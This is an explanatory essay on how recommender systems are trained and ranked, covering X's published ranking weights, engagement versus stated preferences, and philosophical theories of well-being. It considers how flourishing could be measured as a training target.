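# Training recommender systems for user flourishing, and how flourishing could be measured

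## How a recommender is trained and what it is trained on

A recommender system is software that chooses items for a particular person, usually without that person searching for anything. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site, the songs in an automatic playlist and the products on a shop's front page. Facebook personalises its Feed for more than 2 billion users, according to Meta's *Ranking and Content*.

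Most large platforms build these systems around predictions of what a user will do, such as click, like, comment or keep watching. Many researchers think the same methods could serve a better goal. *Better Feeds* (2025), by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) convened, argues for optimising "long-term user value", and rejects the idea that a chronological feed is the only alternative to today's feeds. The goal could be satisfaction, well-being or flourishing. Satisfaction is a user's own rating of an item, a session or a service, whereas well-being is how well the person's life is going, measured by reports of mood, life satisfaction or mental health. The two can differ, since someone could rate every video highly and still lose sleep because of them. Flourishing is broader still. It means a life going well in every respect that matters, including meaning, relationships,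 character and health as well as happiness, though theories differ on which respects those are.

### From candidate items to a ranked feed

A platform has far too many items to examine each time someone opens the app, so the recommender selects what to show in stages. The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large system to follow because the company has published much of the code behind it.

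The first stage gathers candidates. In the notes to its code, X lists two sources, which are posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else that a learned model picks out. That model represents the user and each post as long lists of numbers, which it uses to find posts that are likely to be a good match. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the August 2026 code release with the help of AI, puts the number of candidates at a few thousand per request.

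Next, a more compute-intensive model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share, or report each candidate, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. X's model makes about sixty such predictions per post, by JOPR's count. It bases them on the user's recent behaviour, which in the January 2026 version meant the last 128 posts they had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

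A formula called the value model then combines the predictions into a single score, and the platform sorts the candidates by that score. X selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any that later visibility checks remove.

Finally the platform logs what the user did with each item on the screen, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the prediction models. Take click prediction. Each item shown supplies one example, with outcome y = 1 if the user clicked and y = 0 if not. If the model had predicted a click with probability p, a standard measure of its error is

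loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the user clicked an item, the loss is about 0.1 when the model had predicted a click with probability 0.9, and about 2.3 when it had predicted one with probability 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total loss over a very large number of examples. The loss compares the prediction only with whether the user clicked, so a click the user regretted a minute later counts the same as one they were glad of.

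The log is also incomplete, because it records outcomes only for items that an earlier version of the system showed to users. It has no data on how users would have responded to posts that version ranked too low to be seen. X compensates for this slightly with code that can move one little-seen post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth place in the feed.

### The value model

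In its simplest form the value model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × E(minutes watched) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this item. E(minutes watched) is the expected watch time, which counts the likely case that the user never opens the item as zero minutes. The w's are weights. Here are three invented items for one invented user, with two sets of weights:

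| Item | P(click) | P(like) | E(minutes) | Score with weights 10, 5, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip clip | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 3.60 | 1.40 |
| Friend's post about a new job | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| Half-hour film on bicycle repair | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 3.28 |

The first set of weights ranks the gossip clip first and the film last. The second set puts less weight on clicks and more on time (the direction YouTube moved in 2012), which reverses the order even though the predictions are the same. The distinction between predictions and weights matters for any proposal to "train" a recommender differently, because training produces the predictions, while people can set the weights directly. In X's code, the weights are constants in a configuration file.

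X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"; Antipov, 2026). JOPR read the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and about −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done. Readers who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore mistaken. Reports are also very rare. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the viewer will report a post, the post's score falls by 0.023, about as much as a 5% chance of a like would raise it.

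X also adjusts the summed score. It cuts the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% of its value and the third to 43.75%, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

These numbers change over time. In Twitter's 2023 documentation, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A reply therefore counted 54 times as much as a like, compared with ten times as much in August 2026. Mick, an outsider who reads each release, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 a few months later, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. The published code is also incomplete. Kumari notes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines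 how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

### The signals a platform can use

Other companies have disclosed much less. The fullest account of common practice is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a one-day workshop. The workshop had 18 participants, who represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. The organisers drafted 20 propositions beforehand, and the group spent eight hours refining them and looking for consensus. The discussion was off the record, so the paper sets beside each proposition whatever public evidence supports it, as co-author Jonathan Stray explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2024, *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*).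 The evidence includes research papers, company posts, news reports and the internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

This is a clever way to publish trade knowledge, but it has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a claim of the form "one platform reported". The public evidence is disproportionately about Facebook, because Facebook's documents are the ones that leaked. Several authors worked for platforms, and as a group they thought that signals other than engagement had unrealised potential. The paper is better evidence of what practitioners believe than of how large any effect is.

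Its vocabulary is useful all the same. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available signals into six types:

| Signal | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, share, time spent watching |
| Retention | Whether a user keeps coming back | Active days, sessions |
| Quality score | A rating of an item that is the same for every viewer | Scores for spam, toxicity or informativeness |
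| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about their overall experience, attitudes or life | Rating of the last session, life satisfaction |
| User control | A setting that affects what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Engagement data is abundant, and ranking by engagement keeps people on the platform more than a chronological feed does. Platforms mostly want to increase retention, but the workshop found no agreed method for weighting different kinds of engagement to maximise it. Experiments must be large and long, so a company can test only a few combinations of weights. Ordinary usage logs give more precise estimates, but heavy commenters differ from other users in ways that an analyst can't fully observe, and those differences bias the estimates.

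Survey answers are scarce by comparison, because a platform asks only a small fraction of its users about a small fraction of items. Platforms usually train a model on the answers they get and use it to predict the rest. Stray told Hendrix that predicting a survey answer uses the same technology as predicting a click. Platforms then add the prediction to the value model as another term. Suppose the user in the table above would call the gossip clip worth their time with probability 0.2, the friend's post with probability 0.6 and the film with probability 0.5. Adding this term to the first set of weights, with a weight of 5, changes the scores to 4.6, 5.8 and 5.0, so the friend's post ranks first and the clip drops to last.

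One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which leaves nearly all of the variation in answers unexplained. Five of the seven platforms already used item-level surveys, but this is probably not representative of the industry, since KGI describes the use of surveys as ranking signals as "far from pervasive".

Few people use the controls that let them say what they want from a recommender. Most platforms at the workshop reported that, at most, a few percent of users used any control beyond following. Defaults explain much of this. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to switch the option on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Prompting people or putting the control on every item can help, and one platform raised participation as much as tenfold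 this way. More ambitious designs keep appearing. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky whose workings users can inspect and change.

User-level surveys come closest to measuring well-being and flourishing, but they are the hardest to put into a ranking formula because an answer about the past week covers hundreds of items and doesn't show which of them affected the user.

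### Four places where an objective can sit

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can "optimise for" something, and the objective can differ between them. The topline objective is a goal for the whole company or a large team, such as revenue or daily active users. A team may also have a six-to-twelve-month target, which it measures against a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old system. A launch test is an experiment, typically lasting one or two weeks, that helps decide whether to release a single change. The ranking formula has its own objective, the weighted sum of predictions.

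The levels can conflict. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked by a formula with fewer quality terms. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Removing those terms would have looked like a success in a launch test. Ravi Iyer, a co-author of the workshop paper who had worked at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade a colleague to accept worse numbers now for better ones in two years.

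"Optimise for flourishing" therefore means four different things, depending on where the goal is applied. As a topline objective, it could mean surveying a random sample of users about their lives every quarter and holding managers accountable for the result. That requires no predictions about individual posts, but the company couldn't tell from the trend whether its ranking had caused a change. A team with a holdout can tell, because users are assigned to the new ranking at random. Facebook made such a comparison in 2018, with a survey of 100,000 people and a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. A launch test leaves hardly any time for users' lives to change, so the team needs a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome. The ranking formula is the most demanding place to apply the goal, because it needs a number for each user and item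 before the user has seen the item, and logs record clicks but not which videos made someone's life better. A predicted survey answer or a quality score can go into the formula, but someone then has to show that it is related to flourishing.

The four levels also help resolve a familiar disagreement. People who have worked in and studied large platforms argued in Lawfare that it is wrong to describe these systems as focused solely on engagement, because they use a complex array of signals. Iyer thinks engagement terms still dominate ranking. Both can be right, because a company may care about retention, test for quality before a launch, and still use a ranking formula made up mostly of predicted actions.

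### The alignment problem for recommenders

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to carry out the intentions of its designers and users even though nobody can specify the correct action for every case in advance. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) apply this problem to recommenders, asking how they can enact the values of the individuals and societies they serve. They define values as whatever a person or group considers important in life. The recommender only maximises a score that stands in for those values.

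Stray and colleagues argue that removing harmful content doesn't settle what a recommender should show. A news recommender that never promotes a falsehood must still choose among thousands of true stories, and it needs an objective to do so. Anyone who objects to engagement as that objective needs to propose an alternative, which will also be a metric. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* acknowledges that a metric changes its meaning once it becomes a goal (Goodhart's law), but argues that metrics are necessary at this scale.

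Stray and colleagues also consider whose values count. They include users, the people who make the content, the platform, and people who never use it but are affected by it. These groups want different things, and values can conflict even for a single user. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and there is evidence that dieting videos make such people worse, but this person keeps asking for them. Showing the videos would respect the user's choices but could harm their health. Stray and colleagues leave open whether a platform may, or even must, override the request.

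## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users value

People often watch, click on and reply to things they would rather have skipped. The user with an eating disorder who keeps asking for dieting videos is an extreme case. Economists use the term revealed preference for what someone's choices appear to show they want. A recommender trained only on behaviour relies on revealed preference, because its training is based on the inference that users wanted the videos they watched. When that inference is wrong, predicting behaviour more accurately doesn't help. A platform that forecast every click correctly could use the forecasts to fill a feed with posts the user will click and regret.

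Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that training on behaviour favours the wrong kind, quick emotional reactions rather than considered judgements. Quick reactions are more frequent and differ less from person to person, so they are easier to predict, and a system that optimises for accuracy learns them best. This is a position paper without new data, and it attributes a wide range of problems, including polarisation and poor adolescent mental health, to a few mechanisms, but the point about predictability is plausible without those broader claims. Lerman also cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people evaluated songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads rose to where more people noticed them, so downloads partly reflected a song's position in the list, and its quality,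 as measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Suppose a platform can fill a feed with one of two kinds of content. After each item of kind A, the user continues with probability 0.9, so an average session lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 items. Each item leaves the user slightly worse off, with a value of −0.1, so the average session is worth −1. After each item of kind B, the user continues with probability 0.6, so an average session lasts only 2.5 items, but each item is worth +0.8 and the session is worth +2. Sessions with A are four times as long, even though the user is better off with B.

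The example is incomplete, because someone who knew that a session of A would leave them worse off would never open the app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give users this foresight and find that the problem remains. In their model, each person has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, by working out what an average session is worth, including the part it won't control. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

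The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. In the second the reflective self is done but the impulsive self isn't, and this lasts p/(1 − p) further items, each of which costs W and returns nothing. Adding the phases gives

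items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the second quantity is negative. Here is what happens with v = 3 and W = 1:

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
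| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The changes in the second and third rows both lengthen the session from two items to five, so they look identical in a test that measures session length, but one more than doubles the session's value and the other cuts it by three quarters. The last two rows correspond to a heavy user suddenly announcing that they are deleting their account, so that engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

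In the model, the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it can measure session length and not value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it.

Moreishness isn't bad in itself, because content with an immediate pull is often more enjoyable on reflection too. If an item's value (v) rises along with its moreishness (p), engagement and value can increase together up to a point, then diverge. Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, if content takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it is either more moreish or holds interest longer while being worth less per item.

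This also tells us when engagement is a good target. Suppose p never exceeds a, and the average value of an item never differs from v by more than b. Then the value a user loses when the platform maximises engagement is at most

2b × (items per session at the user's best content) + a(v + b)/(1 − a)

With a and b both at 0.1, v = 3 and a best session of two items, the loss is at most about 0.74, against a session worth about 4. So a platform can safely maximise engagement if its content is of even quality and doesn't leave users wanting much more. The model contains no data, so it can't be used to identify which real platforms fit that description. It also leaves out habit, since yesterday's scrolling has no effect on today's p. Economists, however, have documented self-control problems in social media use.

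### Choosing between tempting and enriching items

On YouTube or Netflix people mostly pick from a menu, so what they choose matters as well as how long they stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model the choice. For a given user, each item has some enrichment, meaning whatever that user really wants from it, and some temptation, meaning its immediate pull. The user takes the option with the highest

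choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is between 0 and 1. When the user later rates the item, the same formula applies with a larger λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate than when they choose. One of the options is always something off the platform.

The options below come from examples in the paper, but the numbers are invented. Enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in choices and 0.75 in ratings, which are typical values in Anwar and colleagues' simulations.

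| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | 6.25 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 9 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 6 | 4.50 | – |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | – |

Suppose a user would otherwise gamble. A recommender that relies on ratings offers the lecture, and the user gambles instead. One that relies on clicks offers cat videos, which the user watches for an enrichment of 1. The science show is the best offer because it is just tempting enough to beat gambling and yields 6. Adding the cat videos alongside it lowers the user's enrichment from 6 to 1, because the user picks them over the show. In most models of recommendation, an extra option does no such harm because the user can ignore it.

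Now suppose the student would otherwise be revising for an exam, which is a better use of their time than the science show. The student would stop revising to watch the show but not to watch the lecture, so the lecture is the best recommendation even though the student would turn it down.

To recommend well, then, the platform has to separate enrichment from temptation, and behaviour alone can't do this because a choice score of 5 could come from many mixtures. A second measurement with a different mixture can. With the weights above, a little algebra gives enrichment = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score, which for the lecture is 9.375 − 1.375 = 8. A real platform sees which item a user picked but never the score behind it, and it doesn't know the weights either. Anwar and colleagues therefore estimate everything together from two kinds of record, the options each user had with the one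 they took, and the ratings they gave afterwards. They assume that the choice scores of off-platform alternatives follow a bell curve, whose position and width the platform can infer from how often people leave. How enriching those alternatives are on average it can't infer, so they suggest asking users in short surveys. The recommender then picks the item with the highest value of

P(user takes it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the alternatives

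The method has so far worked only on simulated users. In the main test, 1,000 of them chose among 250 items and 100 outside alternatives, and the method gave them more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment. This result is expected, because the simulated users followed the model from which the method is derived. A second test used real film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset, but the dataset does not record what the site recommended or what people passed over, so the researchers had to simulate those too. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings reflect no temptation.

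One result of the main simulation complicates the case against optimising for engagement. When the platform's items were on average more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks served users better than recommending by ratings or by pure enrichment, simply because it kept them away from those alternatives.

### How much work it takes to steer a feed

Users could fix the problem themselves by ignoring what they don't value until the system learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the paper's model, a user's reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, and their impulsive self determines how long they listen. For example, someone may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. They listen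 to the singer's songs for longer, so a system that maximises listening time recommends those songs.

Refusing the singer teaches the system something but means going without music for now. If the listener plays whatever comes, they get the smaller reward r(singer) at every step. If they refuse, they get nothing at this step and the larger reward r(calm) afterwards. Someone who discounts the future heavily will give in. Shirali shows that refusal pays only for a listener who plans over more than

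r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) steps

If calm music is worth 1 and the singer 0.5, the listener has to look two steps ahead. If the singer is worth 0.8, they have to look five steps ahead, and at 0.95, twenty. Users therefore have to look furthest ahead when the tempting content is nearly as good as what they want, although each wrong recommendation then does little harm. A listener who doesn't look far enough ahead plays the singer every time, which gives the system no reason to change its recommendations.

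The threshold applies when the system mainly expects listeners who do want the singer. If enough people share the user's taste for calm music, the system can serve them correctly without this sacrifice.

A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering the system easier, because the listener can use it to express disinterest and still play some of the singer's songs. If the singer is worth 0.8 and holds the listener twice as long as calm music does, and the effort of pressing the button counts as a loss of 0.1, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Shirali assumes that the system can already interpret such signals perfectly and that users know what everything is worth to them, so real steering is probably harder. Since few people use such controls, a button would correct few feeds.

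### What users say about their feeds

The theory above predicts a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. The most direct measurement comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

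Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much answers typically vary). But they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the feed is ranked than when it is chronological. Time spent is therefore only weakly consistent with people's stated wishes about the feed as a whole, and it conflicts with their wishes about political tweets.

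The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 SD) and made readers angrier (0.37 SD). Across all tweets, the ranking favoured posts hostile to the other political side (0.24 SD) and left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17 SD). Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions in the survey. The researchers had predicted that ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test their rankings for whether users return.

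Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, which kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side barely changed. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this. Each person's pool was tiny, though, and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have held few civil tweets from political opponents. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

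*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined people's values in life instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature, and trained a language model on human judgements to label the values that posts expressed. They then compared three rankings of the values for each person: how important each value was to the person, how often it appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and how much more likely X was to put a post in the For You feed if the post expressed it.

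People's values correlated moderately with those of the accounts they followed (an average rank correlation of 0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1) but negatively with the values X's algorithm amplified (−0.15). The algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. It also demoted posts about achievement and power, which doesn't fit the common complaint that feeds reward status-seeking. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the misalignment is well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

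A system trained on people's behaviour can promote things they don't value, because some behaviour is a poor sign of what they value. Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies hardly did (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats), presumably because people often reply in order to argue. Yet X gives replies much more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues, who cite Twitter's 2023 documentation directly, put a reply at up to 27 times the weight of a like, not the 54 times that CSMaP's account implies. In August 2026 it was still ten times. If Democrats are replying to posts they object to, X is showing them more of those posts as a result.

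The explanation is neat but rests on little data. The engagement records with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The negative correlation describes only how X reorders posts from accounts people already follow, and those posts are already fairly close to their values. A person may also care about nature without wanting to read about it on X. Whether people are happier with a feed ranked by the values they profess needs a separate test, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) builds such feeds.

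### The case for behaviour as evidence

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, and for good reasons. People answering a survey may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. A survey answer also requires no sacrifice, whereas watching a half-hour film means giving up half an hour. Behavioural data is also more plentiful. Even Kleinberg and colleagues, who don't defend engagement, say that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data and can't easily serve as the only measure of a change.

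The argument that people show what they value by what they give up for it is weaker for feeds than for films. Pausing on a post takes only a second or two, and in the two-self model the user spends much of the session without considering whether it is worth the time. The argument works better for deliberate acts, such as following an account. In the X study, posts from followed accounts matched people's values well. The evidence from X and Twitter is against using some actions, especially replies, as signs of what users value, and against treating every action as approval.

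Stated preferences can also be aspirational. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar and colleagues describe how one of them signed up to Netflix's DVD-by-post service, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. They also cite a study of an online DVD rental service by Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, which found a difference between the films customers queued and the order in which they watched them. The rental records fit both a critic of engagement's explanation, that temptation got in the way of what these people wanted, and a defender's, that they never much wanted to see the films and only liked the idea of having seen them.

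This disagreement is partly ethical, so more data won't settle it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. But someone might say in a survey that they want less celebrity gossip because they vaguely feel they ought to, and still enjoy the gossip without any harm. Anwar and colleagues reply that a recommender has to serve one self or the other, so serving the impulsive one isn't neutral. They suggest letting people choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start, and expect that users would always choose the one that serves the reflective self, because that self would be making the choice. This respects the user's decision, but it assumes that what people say at sign-up should count for more than what they do afterwards.

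A platform can combine surveys with behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using scarce survey answers to find out where engagement is a reliable guide, and then relying on the abundant engagement data there. For example, a platform could ask people to rate a session when it ends and compare the ratings with the session's length. If ratings rise with length up to a point and then fall, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Design changes can also be informative. If switching on autoplay raises viewing of gossip videos far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish, and the platform should give less weight to time spent on it. Similarly, people who still want to watch will carry on after a break reminder, so if many leave as soon as it appears, they were probably watching on impulse.

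## What flourishing could mean as a training target

A platform that combines surveys with behavioural data still has to decide what to measure with them. To measure flourishing, it needs an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually call this "well-being", and they use the word more broadly than survey researchers do, to mean everything that is ultimately good for a person.

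The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and many count only the desires the person would keep if fully informed. Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and not only because people enjoy or want them. This division comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some philosophers reject it, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* offers a more expansive classification, but even these three theories would lead an engineer to build different feeds.

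### The same feed under three theories

We can add some invented facts about the user to the earlier example of the gossip clip, the friend's post about a new job and the film on bicycle repair. She lost her job last month. The clip would make her laugh and do no harm. The friend's post would hurt, but she would send congratulations, which would give the two of them a reason to talk after drifting apart. The film is slow, but she has meant for years to learn to fix her own bicycle, and knowing how to mend a puncture would spare her some walks home in the rain.

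| Item | Hedonist | Informed-desire theorist | Objective list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 1st: a laugh and no pain | 3rd: she wants it only in passing | 3rd: adds nothing to friendship or knowledge |
| Friend's post | 3rd: hurts more than it pleases | 2nd: on reflection she wants to keep the friend | 1st: revives a friendship |
| Repair film | 2nd: dull now, useful later | 1st: serves a plan she has had for years | 2nd: teaches her something |

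The three theorists agree about how seeing each item would affect her but disagree about which effects are good for her, so a more accurate prediction model wouldn't reconcile their rankings. Ranking by click probability also puts the clip first, but it matches the hedonist's choice only because this clip is funny. A clip that made her furious could have the same click probability.

The theories often agree. A scam that takes her savings is bad for her on all of them, and if she still had her job, the friend's news would probably be good for her on all of them. A platform can make some progress using such cases before it has to pick a theory.

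### Trouble for each theory

Hedonism looks the easiest to turn into a target, because people can report how they feel. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. On that measure, four hours of mildly amusing scrolling at intensity 1 score 4, and an hour with friends at intensity 3 scores 3, so a recommender that maximised the total would favour the scrolling. Philosophers similarly object that if only the total counts, a long enough oyster life, with its faint pleasure, is worth more than eighty years of a full human one. J.S. Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind, and that people who have experienced both kinds should judge which are better. A platform could survey those people. Mill's critics say that once the "nobility" of a pleasure counts as well as its pleasantness, the theory is no longer hedonism.

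Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that people could plug into for life to have any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel. If plugging in would be a mistake, pleasant experience isn't all that matters, and a feed that made a lonely person feel popular without giving them friends would lack something important. Hedonists can answer that the intuition against the machine is useful because people who value reading or games for their own sake probably get more pleasure from them than people who pursue pleasure directly.

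Desire theories avoid the experience machine objection, because hallucinating that you wrote a novel doesn't satisfy the desire to write one. They also suited economists, who could measure desires through revealed preference. But people aren't always better off when they get what they want at the moment, since a furious adolescent may want to hurt himself to get back at his mother. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime doesn't help much either. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Taking it would satisfy thousands of desires, yet there seems to be no reason to start. An app is similar if people open it each morning to satisfy a craving it created.

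Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves the problem of the addictive drug, since most people would rather not be addicts. It doesn't help with the case of a man who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener, so desire theorists ask what people would want if they were informed. Feeds make it hard for users to be informed in this sense, because much of what users know about their options comes from what the feed has already shown them.

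The informed-desire theory also has an awkward consequence for recommendation, because it holds that a person benefits only from getting something they actually want. If the user in the example had never thought of repairing a bicycle, the film would satisfy none of her desires, even if she would have wanted to learn had she known how easy it was. A platform that still counted the film as benefiting her would be relying on an objective list and treating her hypothetical desire as evidence of what belongs on it.

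Somebody has to write that list, and philosophers have no method for doing so beyond considered judgement, although the other two theories also rest on judgement. Critics call the lists élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. A hybrid theory avoids this by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it. Friendship would then raise the rank of the friend's post only for users who care about the friend. This is probably the best available option for a recommender, because it gives the platform a target beyond momentary wants but still depends on what the user enjoys or wants.

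### From theories to questionnaires

Psychologists have measures that fit each theory more or less closely. Mood reports suit hedonism. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (Docherty and Biega, 2022) explains that in these reports, people say how often and how intensely they felt happy, sad, angry or joyful over some period.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, measures satisfaction with life as a whole. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and the last is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The other three cover having excellent living conditions, being satisfied with life and having got the important things one wants. The score is the sum of the ratings, from 5 to 35, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public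 Health. In the University of Connecticut's *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), a copy with a scoring key, 20 is neutral, 21 to 25 is slightly satisfied, 26 to 30 is satisfied and anything higher is extremely satisfied. Someone who scores 25 would move from "slightly satisfied" to "satisfied" by rating one statement a point higher.

Docherty and Biega class this scale as hedonistic, along with mood reports. That seems wrong, or at least too quick, because none of the five statements mentions pleasure. Someone nursing a dying parent might agree with most of them during a miserable year. People respond to the statements by comparing their life with their own ideal, which is closer to a desire theory. A shorter alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, on a scale from 0 to 10. Stray (2020) notes in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*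 that the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions.

Objective list theorists need questions about separate domains. The psychologist Martin Seligman proposed five, known as PERMA: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity, not clicks), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire based on this list, and the flourishing measure by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele both cover several domains. The answers are still self-reports, but a researcher has decided in advance that relationships are part of flourishing, whatever the respondent thinks of them.

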